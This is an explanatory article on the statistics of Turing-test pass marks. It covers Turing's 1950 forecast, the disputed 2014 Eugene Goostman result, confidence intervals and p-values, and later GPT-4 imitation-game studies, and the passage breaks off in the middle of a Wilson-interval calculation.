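# How many judges and conversations a Turing test needs: the statistics of the 30% pass mark

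## The imitation game, the 2014 claim and the statistics needed to judge it

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the imitation game, to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. People question the machine and give verdicts on it, so a claim that a machine has passed rests on a count of verdicts, and statistics are needed to judge how much that count can prove.

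### The game and its two formats

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game for three people. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, who sit apart and are known only as X and Y, and then has to say which is which. The man tries to make the questioner answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the questioner, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the version now usual, the players' sex no longer matters, and a human and a machine each try to convince the questioner that they are the human. The questioner is called the judge ("interrogator" in many papers), and the hidden players are called witnesses, which was also Turing's word.

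A three-party test has one judge and two witnesses, a human and a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave judges a split screen with a conversation on each side and up to five minutes to question both witnesses. The judges then had to pick the one they thought was human. This is a forced choice, with no option to answer "both", "neither" or "unsure", so a judge who guesses will pick the machine half the time. The machine's fooling rate, which Jones and Bergen call the win rate, is the share of verdicts in which judges take it for the human. The remaining verdicts go to the real human, so a fooling rate of 50% means judges chose the machine as often as the human.

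In a two-party test, the judge questions a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing mentioned this variant in passing and likened it to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Jones and Bergen expect this version to be easier for the machine. The judge has to compare the witness with a mental picture of how people write instead of with a real person, and may also be wrong about how many witnesses are machines. A judge who calls every witness human gives the machine a perfect score.

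That same judge would call every real person human too, so a two-party result needs a human baseline, which is how often judges take real people for human under the same conditions. Jones and Bergen cite an earlier two-party test in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had a fooling rate of 54%. The model did about as well as a person if judges recognised 55% of the real people as human, but far worse if they recognised 95%.

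### The announcement of June 2014

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading in England announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that plays a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had become the first machine to pass the Turing test. According to the university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), its School of Systems Engineering organised the event at the Royal Society in London with RoboLaw, an EU-funded organisation that studies the regulation of robots. Thirty judges each held five paired conversations, each with a human and one of five competing programs, and Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The organisers' pass mark was 30%, taken from a forecast in Turing's paper. Their later account, Warwick and Shah's *Can machines think?* (2015), puts the count at 10 judges out of 30, including judges who answered "unsure", which the score sheets allowed.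 News outlets in Britain, Ireland and the United States quickly reported the pass, including the BBC (*Computer AI passes Turing test in 'world first'*), RTÉ, MPR News (*Human or machine?*, 2014), The Christian Science Monitor (*Computer program passes Turing test*) and Physics Today (*Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test*, 2014). The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad soon called the claim "nonsense" in a remark that the BBC reprinted, and Murray Shanahan also disputed it, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

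The science writer Bennie Mols, one of the 30 judges, pointed out in Communications of the ACM that Turing never mentioned how many judges would need to take part. Most of the coverage missed this gap.

### Verdicts as a sample

Turing thought it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by a Gallup poll, but he also imagined running the game with a number of interrogators and having "statistics compiled to show how often the right identification was given". Those statistics behave much like poll results, so a poll is a good example of how they work.

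A pollster who wants to know what share of a town supports a new tram line picks 100 residents at random and finds that 59 do. A different 100 residents would have given a somewhat different count. The judges in a Turing test are a sample in the same way. The score sheets show whether Eugene fooled these particular 30 people in these particular conversations, so that result doesn't need to be estimated. But "the machine passed" is a claim about what the machine can do, and so it also covers other judges and other conversations.

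How far does a sample tend to stray from the truth? Write *p* for the true share in favour, and score each answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The variance of a single answer (its average squared distance from the mean) is *p*(1 − *p*). If the answers are independent of each other, their variances add, so the total of *n* answers has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Turning the total into a share means dividing by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². What remains is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and its square root is the standard error:

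standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

This is roughly the typical distance between the share in a sample and the share in the population. The pollster does not know *p*, so they use the observed 0.59, which gives √(0.59 × 0.41 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Because *n* sits under a square root, four times as many answers only halve the standard error. With a true share of 50% the calculation gives these values:

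| People polled | Standard error (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | ±19.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 400 | 2.5 | ±4.9 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | ±2.4 |

Each further gain in precision requires a much larger sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, says that doubling a sample of 1,000 reduces the margin of error by only about one percentage point. The true share affects the error much less than the sample size does. The error is largest when the share is 50%, but at 30% a sample of 100 still has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

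The last column of the table rests on a rule of thumb: in about 95% of samples, the observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Going that far in both directions from the observed 59% gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 49.4% to 68.6%. The poll is compatible with a comfortable majority for the tram and also, just, with a narrow defeat. Had 400 people given the same 59%, the interval would have run from 54.2% to 63.8%. (The rule is an approximation, and with only a few dozen answers it becomes rough. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count, is then safer.)

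The 95% attached to the interval from 49.4% to 68.6% describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true value over many repetitions, provided its assumptions hold. It is not the probability that the true share lies in this particular interval, which either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists treating it as that probability among the common misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret such results, found that a high proportion overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

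### Testing a claim against a number

A confidence interval estimates a share. Often, though, a pollster wants to know whether the data support a definite claim, for instance that most of the town wants the tram. The usual procedure is to try to reject a statement that contradicts the claim, called the null hypothesis. For the tram, the null hypothesis is that true support is 50%.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the calculation were true. If support were exactly 50%, the probability that a random sample of 100 would contain 59 or more supporters is 0.044. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only results in the direction of the claim. A two-sided test also counts results equally far in the other direction, 41 supporters or fewer, and gives 0.089. By convention, researchers call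 a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so 59 supporters is a significant result on the one-sided test but not on the two-sided test. Greenland and colleagues consider a one-sided test appropriate when the question has a direction, as "more than half" and "more than 30% of judges" do. But researchers have to choose the test before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the answer they want.

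The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.044 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 4.4% chance of being true. A large p-value does not show that the null hypothesis is true either. The 59 answers fit a true share of 50% reasonably well, but they fit 55% and 65% at least as well.

A test can also miss a difference that exists. Its power is the probability that it will reach significance when the true share differs from the null hypothesis by a stated amount. If 55% of the town wants the tram, a one-sided test on 100 people will detect the majority only about 24% of the time. With 400 people, power rises to about 64%, and reaching the 80% that researchers commonly aim for takes roughly 620. Power is useful for planning a study, but once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which true shares are compatible with them.

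### What more verdicts cannot fix

All of this arithmetic deals with random error, the luck of who is sampled. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) compares it to the way a hand of cards varies from one deal to the next, with the luck evening out over enough deals.

Now suppose the pollster had stood at an existing tram stop. The people there already ride trams, and perhaps 80% of them want another line. Asking 10,000 of them would still give about 80%, now with a margin of less than one point, but the estimate for the town would be just as wrong. This error is systematic, which means it pushes the answers in one direction, so collecting more answers doesn't cancel it. A narrow interval then makes matters worse, because it makes the wrong figure look reliable.

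A poll's reported margin of error leaves out three sources of error, according to Pew Research Center: people whom the pollster had no chance of reaching, people who decline to answer, and people who misunderstand the question or misreport their views. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 American election polls with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, where sampling error alone would produce 5%. Some voters change their minds late, so not all of the excess is a fault of the polling. In India in 2021, two surveys estimated how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, one with a median of about 25,000 respondents and the other with about 2,700. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared both with official records and found that the large survey was off by 37% on average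 and the small one by 14%.

Turing tests have the same problem. AAPOR restricts the margin of sampling error to surveys in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and neither the 2014 event nor the experiments of Jones and Bergen chose judges that way. Warwick and Shah assembled a deliberately varied group, including a television actor and a member of the House of Lords. Jones and Bergen recruited psychology students and paid online volunteers. These are reasonable ways to find judges, but a confidence interval from such a group accounts only for chance variation in sampling similar people. The layout of the score sheet or a short time limit can also bias every verdict in the same direction. For claims about people in general, the interval is best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

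### The parts of a pass claim

The claim that Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test depends on several decisions. Somebody chose 30% as the pass mark and decided how to count an "unsure" verdict. The result, 10 out of 30, has the sampling error of a small poll. The claim also implies a null hypothesis, which the announcement did not state, and showing that a machine beats 30% is different from showing that judges cannot tell it from a person. The number of verdicts from each judge matters as well as the number of judges, because the standard error assumes independent verdicts, and a judge who is easy to fool once is probably easy to fool again. The organisers also chose the length of each conversation, the judges, and the humans the machine competed against. Developers who publish a test score for an AI model make most of the same decisions, with test questions in place of judges.

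## Where the 30% pass mark comes from and what could replace it

The 30% comes from a prediction Turing made in his 1950 paper about how well computers would play the imitation game by around 2000. In the same paper, he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a comparison that has no percentage in it. The argument over the 2014 announcement is largely about which of these two passages, if either, defines a pass.

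### Turing's question and Turing's forecast

On the first pages of his paper, Turing described a party game with a man and a woman, then asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" with a machine in the man's place. By this standard, a machine does well if it fools judges as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. Turing did not guess how often that is, so anyone applying the standard has to run both games and count the judges' mistakes.

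The percentage appears much later, where Turing states his own beliefs before answering objections. He expected that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an "average interrogator" would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Such a judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time, and this is the only source of the pass mark. In the same sentence, he gives the computers' storage capacity as about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. A date and a memory size make sense in a prediction about engineering, but it is hard to see why a definition of success would include them.

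One passage does help the organisers. Near the end of the paper, Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, notes that commentators have paid this passage little attention. The passage suggests that Turing did picture somebody running five-minute games around the year 2000 and counting the mistakes. But he meant those games to check his forecast. If a machine fooled 30% of the judges, he would have been right about the progress of computers, but that would not settle what counts as a pass.

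Gonçalves doubts that Turing was proposing a practical experiment. Turing's text contains four different line-ups (a man and a woman, a machine and a woman, two machines, a machine and a man) instead of one well-defined experiment. Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment and the 30% as a rough round number that stands for a cultural change, after which people could speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted". This reading is possible, but it treats Turing's remark about "doing the experiment" as mostly rhetoric.

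Turing returned to the subject in January 1952, in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. This time he described what a machine had to do to pass. Its pretence had to be "reasonably convincing" and fool "a considerable portion of a jury" whose members were not experts on machines. Each jury would judge "quite a number of times" and would sometimes be dealing with a real man. Turing gave no percentage. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

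### The dispute over the 2014 pass mark

Warwick and Shah, who ran the 2014 event, quoted Turing's forecast in their account of the event and then restated the forecast as a rule that a machine must cause wrong identifications more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations to pass. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already rejected this reading the week of the announcement, in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*. He said that Turing made a prediction and never set any such number as the condition for passing.

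The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, added an argument based on dates in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*. Turing expected machines to fool 30% of judges by 2000, but he did not expect one to pass until 2050 at the earliest. If both statements are right, fooling 30% of judges can't be the same as passing. This is probably the best textual argument against the organisers, but it is not conclusive. Turing made the first prediction in 1950 and the second on the radio in 1952. He may have become more cautious in between, or the second prediction may have assumed a much harder interrogation than five minutes of chat.

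Other objections have less to do with the number. Aaronson thought it mattered more that Eugene could produce nothing close to the sample dialogue in Turing's paper, in which a machine discusses Mr Pickwick and Christmas. He also repeated the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's comparison of trying to reach AI by fooling ever more naive people to trying to reach powered flight by jumping ever higher on a pogo stick. Harnad, in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* (2014), called the forecast a "throwaway remark". In his view, the test requires a machine whose abilities nobody could tell from a real person's, for a lifetime if need be, so no percentage from a series of short chats could amount to a pass.

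Harnad's version would rule out a 50% mark as firmly as a 30% one. But nobody can run a lifelong test, and anyone who claims that a machine is indistinguishable from a person will have to rely on a finite number of verdicts from a finite number of people. Harnad accepts that success would come by degrees. His version may well capture what Turing was ultimately after, but it doesn't help an experimenter decide how to report results.

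Warwick and Shah (2015) came closest to replying in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, published at the end of that year. They conceded that the sentence looks more like a prediction, but defended using it because it is the only place where Turing stated parameters for the game together with a clear hurdle. They also argued that passing is not evidence of human-level intelligence, so critics who rejected the result because Eugene was obviously not intelligent had misunderstood the test.

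The second point is fair to Turing's text, but the first overlooks the man-woman comparison, which also sets a pass mark, and measuring its value takes only a second set of games. The 30% mark also changed from "more than 30%" in the earlier paper to "30% or more" in the later one, which is closer to Turing's wording. With 30 judges, nine wrong verdicts would be enough only under the later rule. Warwick and Shah also inferred from the word "jury" that twelve judges are enough, in which case a machine would pass by fooling four of them.

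The organisers can reasonably say that Eugene's score, taken at face value, fulfilled Turing's forecast about 14 years late, as Copeland concedes in HuffPost. The evidence that Turing meant the forecast as a pass mark is weak. Even so, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, noted that a 30% rate had become a target in some discussions, and they called it arbitrary. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, still saw a need to clarify in a parenthesis that the 70% figure belongs to a prediction and not to the criterion.

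### What a fixed 30% or 50% would establish

To be useful, a pass mark has to correspond to something worth knowing, whether or not it has Turing's authority. A machine that reaches a fixed 30% mark deceives people fairly often, and fooling three people in ten is already a serious matter for somebody worried about fraud. But in a forced choice, a judge who is right 70% of the time is doing much better than chance, so judges can usually spot a machine at 30%.

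Whether a machine reaches 30% also depends on how the organisers count verdicts. If "unsure" counts in the machine's favour, as it did in 2014, a machine can score without saying anything. Warwick and Shah describe a game from that event in which the chatbot Cleverbot sent no replies, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge tried several openings, then marked it "unsure". If three judges in ten did the same, a machine that never replied would pass the test. Warwick and Shah present this as a quirk of Turing's design, but it results at least as much from combining a low pass mark with generous scoring. A judge who had to say which of two witnesses was human would presumably choose one who answered over one who stayed silent.

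A 50% mark in a forced-choice test needs no separate human baseline, because every game includes a human. It also has a clearer meaning than 30%, because it is the rate expected if judges can't tell the two witnesses apart. Jones and Bergen prefer 50% for this reason, especially when the practical question is whether people online can tell who they are talking to.

The drawback is that judges who make no effort also score 50%. A bored volunteer who always picks the left-hand witness will choose the machine half the time if it is on the left in half of the games. Experimenters can guard against this by including a machine that attentive judges should catch. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and decided in advance that GPT-4 could pass only if judges recognised ELIZA more often than chance. It is also hard to show that a rate really is 50%. Failing to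 find a difference from 50% is not enough, because a small test is likely to miss one.

### GPT-4 against chance and against people

In a two-party test, a judge can call every witness human, so the 50% mark no longer has a clear meaning. The natural replacement is the human baseline, which a machine matches if these judges call it human as often as they call people human.

The 2024 study by Jones and Bergen shows how much the choice between the two marks can matter. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and randomly assigned them to five groups of about 100. One group acted as human witnesses. The other four were judges, each group facing one kind of witness: GPT-4, the older model GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. Every judge had a single five-minute conversation and then said whether the witness was a human or an AI. Jones and Bergen prompted the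 language models to act like a young person who used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. They also delayed the models' messages, because instant replies would have revealed that the witness was an AI.

Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%. For real people the figure was 67%.

Whether GPT-4's score of 54% counts as a pass depends on the benchmark. Its 95% credible interval ran from 44% to 63%, which includes 50%. (A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. It contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the statistical model and its starting assumptions.) ELIZA's interval, from 15% to 31%, lay well below 50%, so the judges had been paying attention. Jones and Bergen therefore announced that GPT-4 had passed. But GPT-4 fell short of the human baseline. Real people scored 13 points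 higher, and a gap that large would be unlikely if the two true rates were equal (p = 0.017).

The human comparison is a better guide than the 50% mark to whether judges could tell GPT-4 from a person. If half of the witnesses had been GPT-4 and half had been people, then at these rates the judges would have been right about 67% of the people and 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses, or 56.5% overall, which is slightly better than guessing. Comparing GPT-4 with the 50% mark doesn't show this small ability because the judges tended to answer "human", which raised the pass rates of both GPT-4 and people.

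ELIZA's result also suggests that the 30% mark is not demanding. Its interval reached 31%, so the data can't quite rule out that this 1960s program would fool 30% of such judges in the long run.

A weakness of the human baseline is that it changes over time. Jones and Bergen think that judges identified people as human only 67% of the time because of what they now expect of AI. When chatbots were poor, it was easy to recognise a person, but a judge who believes that machines can write like people will start to suspect the people too. The comparison within one experiment is still fair, because judges apply the same suspicion to both kinds of witness. But a machine that matched people at 67% would have done something rather different from one that matched them at 95%, even though both would pass.

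### Turing's own comparison, tried in 2025

Almost nobody has used the man-woman game as a pass mark, although it is the comparison Turing wrote down. Scholars disagree about whether he meant it seriously. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland reports that the biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed it as a "red herring". Copeland considers it part of the protocol for scoring the test. On his reading, the machine has to match the man's success rate in that game, but it doesn't have to imitate a woman.

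Turing's mark differs from the human baseline because the man in his game is pretending, just as the machine is, while a human witness in a two-party test only has to act naturally. If the man is bad at pretending, the mark is easy for the machine to reach. If he is so good that judges can only guess, he fools them in 50% of games, and Turing's mark is the same as the chance mark. The right figure would be 30% only if men fooled judges in about 30% of games.

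Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They started with 210 participants and 42 games of each kind, then removed those in which OpenAI's server failed or somebody misunderstood their role, leaving 37 of each kind. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and could question them with no time limit. At the end, the judge labelled one laptop "computer" and the other "human" in the computer games, or "man" and "woman" in the other games.

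GPT-4-Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, played the machine. Its instructions were to pose as a student at the university, choose a unisex name, write formally in no more than two sentences, make human-style grammatical errors and deny being a robot.

The judges identified the computer in 36 of 37 games (97%) and the man in 16 of 37 (43%), so the men's fooling rate was 57% and the machine's was 3%. Even with so few games, the gap is far too large to be luck. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 73% for the men, while the machine's ends at 14%.

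The two games drew on different groups of students, because Temtsin and colleagues kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the computer games and psychologists out of the man-woman games, but it is hard to believe that this could produce a gap of 54 points. A more important limit is that the result comes from one model with one prompt. Models from the same family played Jones and Bergen's slangy young person, who fooled 54% of judges, and the formal student at Canterbury, who fooled 3%. The tests also differed in the number of witnesses and the time allowed, so these two studies can't show how much of the difference is due to the prompt. They also don't support a general claim that GPT-4 passes or fails.

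Since the men's rate was not significantly different from 50%, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that future experimenters could skip the man-woman games and use chance as the mark. This would save a lot of work, as each man-woman game needs three people and lasted about 24 minutes on average. But the interval runs from 39% to 73%, so the true rate for men could be 40%, which would make a 50% mark harder than Turing's, or 70%, which would make it much easier. Based on these data, 30% seems too low. If men elsewhere do roughly as well at pretending to be women as they did at Canterbury, a machine that fools a third of its judges does not make them "decide wrongly as often" as they do with men.

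### When judges prefer the machine

Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before, but he did not discuss what to conclude if the judge is wrong more often. This happened in Jones and Bergen's later three-party study, cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, in which judges took GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt for the human in 73% of games.

Such a machine passes easily under the rule that Temtsin and colleagues apply. The rule requires only that the judge do no better against the machine than against the man, and a judge who is right 27% of the time does no better. This rule is sensible if the worry is deception, because a program that people trust more than they trust each other is a bigger problem than one they trust equally.

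If a pass means that the machine is indistinguishable from a person, though, 73% is a failure. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine as the human half the time. These judges picked it almost three times as often as they picked the real person, so they must have noticed some difference in the conversations and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their verdicts would give the right answer in 73% of games.

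Judges who play once and never learn the result don't know that they should reverse their verdicts. So a rate far above 50% depends on what judges currently believe about how humans and machines write, and those beliefs could change quickly. If judges learned that the wittier or more casual witness was usually the machine, they could start to choose the other one as the human, and the rate would drop without any change in the machine. An experimenter could check this by telling some judges how earlier games had turned out.

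A high fooling rate may also come partly from human witnesses who put little effort into the conversation. In one of the 2014 games that Warwick and Shah published, the judge called Eugene human and the real human a machine. The human's replies were short and disjointed, and Warwick and Shah did not find the verdict surprising.

A small number of games can also produce a rate above 50% by chance. Wellyanto and colleagues devised a version of the game in which judges try to recognise one of the researchers, whom they know. In ten rounds, a system built on ten years of that researcher's messages competed with friends impersonating the researcher, and judges picked the system seven times. The setup is close to what Turing had in mind, since the machine and the human were both pretending. But ten tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time, and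 Wellyanto and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

So the claim has to include the direction of the test. A lower limit is enough to claim that a machine fools people at least as often as a human does, but claiming that it can't be told from a human also requires an upper limit. A rate of 73% would be outside any reasonable band around 50%.

### What a yes or no leaves out

The table below compares the observed rates from the two GPT-4 studies with the different marks, ignoring sampling error. The last column uses the rate for real people in the two-party test and the rate for men pretending to be women in the three-party test.

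| Machine | Study | Fooling rate | 30% mark | 50% mark | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Jones and Bergen | 22% | fail | fail | fail (67%) |
| GPT-3.5 | Jones and Bergen | 50% | pass | pass | fail (67%) |
| GPT-4 | Jones and Bergen | 54% | pass | pass | fail (67%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Temtsin and colleagues | 3% | fail | fail | fail (57%) |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both pass in some columns and fail in others, and they have the same result in every column. ELIZA and GPT-4-Turbo also have the same result as each other in every column, although judges took ELIZA for human about eight times as often as GPT-4-Turbo.

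Every pass mark has this effect, because it reduces a continuous rate to pass or fail. Machines at 31% and 73% both pass a 30% test, while machines at 3% and 29% both fail it, even though 29% is much closer to 31% than to 3%. Near the mark, a single judge can decide the outcome. A pass or fail result also leaves out the uncertainty in the measured rate. In the other half of Wellyanto and colleagues' study, the researcher took part in person, and judges preferred the system to the researcher it was modelled on in 7 of 20 rounds. That is 35%, so the system passes a 30% test. The exact 95% interval runs from 15% to 59%, so the true rate could be half the pass mark or almost double it.

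A pass also doesn't show how the wrong verdicts are spread over the judges. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is an abstraction made by averaging a whole jury's verdicts, not an actual person. An average of 30% could come from ten judges who are each wrong in three games out of ten, or from three judges who are always fooled and seven who never are. The difference matters to anyone who wants to protect people from deception, and in the second case it would be worth finding out who the three are.

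A pass mark is useful when a decision has only two outcomes. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that began in 1991, offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that could convince half of a jury that it was human, so the organisers needed a rule for whether to pay. In research, fixing the mark beforehand stops experimenters from choosing a flattering one afterwards, which helps when there are four to choose from. In both cases, the rate can still be published with the verdict. Readers who know that GPT-4 scored 54%, that people scored 67% and that each figure comes from about 100 conversations can apply whichever mark suits their question, which they couldn't do if they knew only that GPT-4 passed.

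## What ten verdicts out of thirty show about Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman's 33% comes from 30 short games, and the organisers have published enough detail for anyone to recount the verdicts. The total depends on how "unsure" verdicts are scored, and under any scoring rule, luck can change a result based on only 30 verdicts by a lot. Eugene also scored highest of five programs, so its score probably overstates its ability.

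### The contest at the Royal Society

Warwick and Shah ran the contest in six sessions on 6 and 7 June 2014. Each session had a new set of five judges and five human witnesses, but the same five programs: Eugene Goostman, Elbot, JFred, Ultra Hal and Cleverbot. A session had five rounds, and in each round all five judges played a three-party game at the same time, which made 25 games per session and 150 in total. The pairings rotated so that each judge met every program and every human in the session once. Eugene therefore played 30 games, each with a different judge.

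This design was sensible because 30 verdicts from 30 people are much closer to independent than 30 verdicts from six people would be. The judges' numbers and game times also show that Eugene had one or two successes in every session, so the result doesn't come from a single unusual group of judges.

The judges saw the two conversations side by side, without knowing which side the machine was on. They had confirmed to the organisers that they knew every pair consisted of one human and one machine. In a 2015 letter to Communications of the ACM, Shah and Warwick described the task as determining which was which. But judges marked each witness separately on the score sheet, as human, machine or unsure. A judge could therefore call both witnesses human, or both machines, although one of the two answers had to be wrong. Judges who chose "machine" also rated how human the conversation was, from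 0 to 100. Those who chose "human" guessed the person's sex and age group and whether English was their first language.

The organisers' papers differ on what the judges could see while they filled in the sheet. According to the main paper, they reread both transcripts before deciding. In *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, Warwick and Shah (2016) write that the screen cut off and the judges had to rely on their first impression. Bennie Mols, the judge who wrote about the day for Communications of the ACM, remembers the screen going blank when time ran out, which supports the second account. Judges who work from memory are presumably more likely to be unsure.

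### Six judges fooled and four unsure

Of the ten judges who did not mark Eugene as a machine, six (Judges 2, 3, 10, 20, 29 and 30) marked it as human and four (Judges 8, 12, 19 and 21) were unsure.

Judge 2, an actress and writer, asked the human witness about her worst memory, and she described disappointing exam results. Eugene refused to say what it had eaten for breakfast, asked about the judge's job and then suggested that the judge's books might be tedious. Judge 2 marked the woman as a machine and Eugene as a human. Judge 3 also took Eugene for human, despite being an expert on machines and robotics. Eugene had declined to tell this judge its weight, citing its grandfather's advice.

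Some judges who thought Eugene was human did not picture the 13-year-old Ukrainian boy it was meant to be. Judge 10 thought it was a teenage girl, and Judge 20 thought it was an adult man whose first language was English. Only Judge 30's description, a male teenager who was not a native English speaker, clearly fits the character.

Warwick and Shah attribute most of these verdicts to Eugene's habit of asking questions and changing the subject, which made its side of the screen livelier than the human's. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) credits idiosyncrasy, inquisitiveness and occasional grammatical errors. These explanations are plausible, but they come from studying the ten games in which Eugene fooled the judge. Eugene may have asked just as many questions in the 20 games where judges caught it. Warwick and Shah say it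 often did worse when the judge dominated the conversation, but they don't print those games.

Some of the verdicts are hard to interpret. Judge 12 was unsure whether Eugene was a machine but gave it 100 out of 100 for human-like conversation, a rating judges were supposed to give only to machines. Judge 16 marked Eugene as a machine and also gave it 100. Under the organisers' rule, Judge 12's verdict counts as a success for Eugene and Judge 16's as a failure, though the two judges seem to have had much the same opinion of the conversation.

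Three more judges recognised Eugene as a machine but failed to identify the human. Judges 9 and 14 thought the human was a machine too, and Judge 11 was unsure. The table below groups all 30 judges by their two verdicts. The last column shows how many points Eugene would have scored if the judges had been forced to choose between the witnesses, as explained later.

| Judges | Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the human | Points for Eugene in a forced choice |
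|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 30 | human | machine | 1 each |
| 21 | unsure | machine | 1 |
| 3, 10, 20, 29 | human | human | ½ each |
| 8 | unsure | unsure | ½ |
| 9, 14 | machine | machine | ½ each |
| 12, 19 | unsure | human | 0 |
| 11 | machine | unsure | 0 |
| the other 17 | machine | human | 0 |

### What counts as a wrong identification

Eugene fooled 6 of 30 judges, or 20%, if only the verdict "human" counts as a success. Adding the four "unsure" verdicts gives 10 of 30, or 33%, the published score. Adding the three judges who were wrong or unsure about the human gives 13 of 30, or 43%.

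Warwick and Shah defend the middle figure with Turing's own wording. He forecast the judge's chance of "making the right identification", and a judge who answers "unsure" has not identified anything. They also point out that they could have claimed 43% on a reading they take from a 2000 article by Traiger, in which the right identification means getting both witnesses right. They prefer to count only mistakes about the machine, which they call the stricter line.

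The argument from the wording is reasonable, and the organisers didn't invent the "unsure" option to help Eugene, since they had already used it in their 2008 and 2012 contests. But their rule is strict only compared with the 43%. In the 1952 radio discussion, Turing spoke of jurors being "taken in by the pretence", and a judge who can't decide hasn't been taken in.

The announcement is harder to defend than the rule. The University of Reading told the press that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, but according to the score sheets, it convinced 20%. The other 13 percentage points came from judges who said they didn't know.

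Huma Shah, who organised the contest with Warwick, had foreseen the problem. A December 2016 post on Shah's blog page *Humane Humanoids vs. Mercantile Homo Sapiens* (2017) mentions many emails pleading for the 2014 tests to leave out the "unsure" score and says that the media backlash proved the concern right. Asked in an interview posted that October whether a machine had passed the Turing test, Shah answered, "No, not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged." Shah considered the 2014 result at most a first hurdle cleared, and even that depended on how one reads a single statement of Turing's.

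### The verdicts as a forced choice

Each judge's two verdicts also allow an estimate of how Eugene would have done in a forced choice. Suppose each judge would pick the witness they had rated more human, with "human" above "unsure" and "unsure" above "machine". Eugene then wins with Judges 2, 21 and 30, and ties with the seven judges who gave both witnesses the same verdict. Counting each tie as half a win gives Eugene 6.5 out of 30, or about 22%.

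This estimate is rough. Eugene would have won 3 games (10%) if every tie had gone against it and 10 games (33%) if every tie had gone its way. Four of the seven ties come from judges who called both witnesses human, and most of those judges probably leaned towards one witness. The ratings out of 100 might have shown which, but judges were asked for them only when they chose "machine". People who know they must choose may also question the witnesses differently, for instance by asking both the same thing.

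Still, the exercise shows how much the published score depends on the format. In at least 20 of the 30 games, the judge rated the real person as more human than Eugene. Judges 12 and 19 did too, but their verdicts count towards Eugene's 33%.

### What 30 verdicts can prove

Suppose the organisers' count of 10 is right. How far could the true fooling rate be from 33%?

With this few verdicts, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simple 1.96 rule. It tries out every possible true rate *p*, works out the standard error that *p* would imply, and keeps *p* if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

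|10/30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / 30 )

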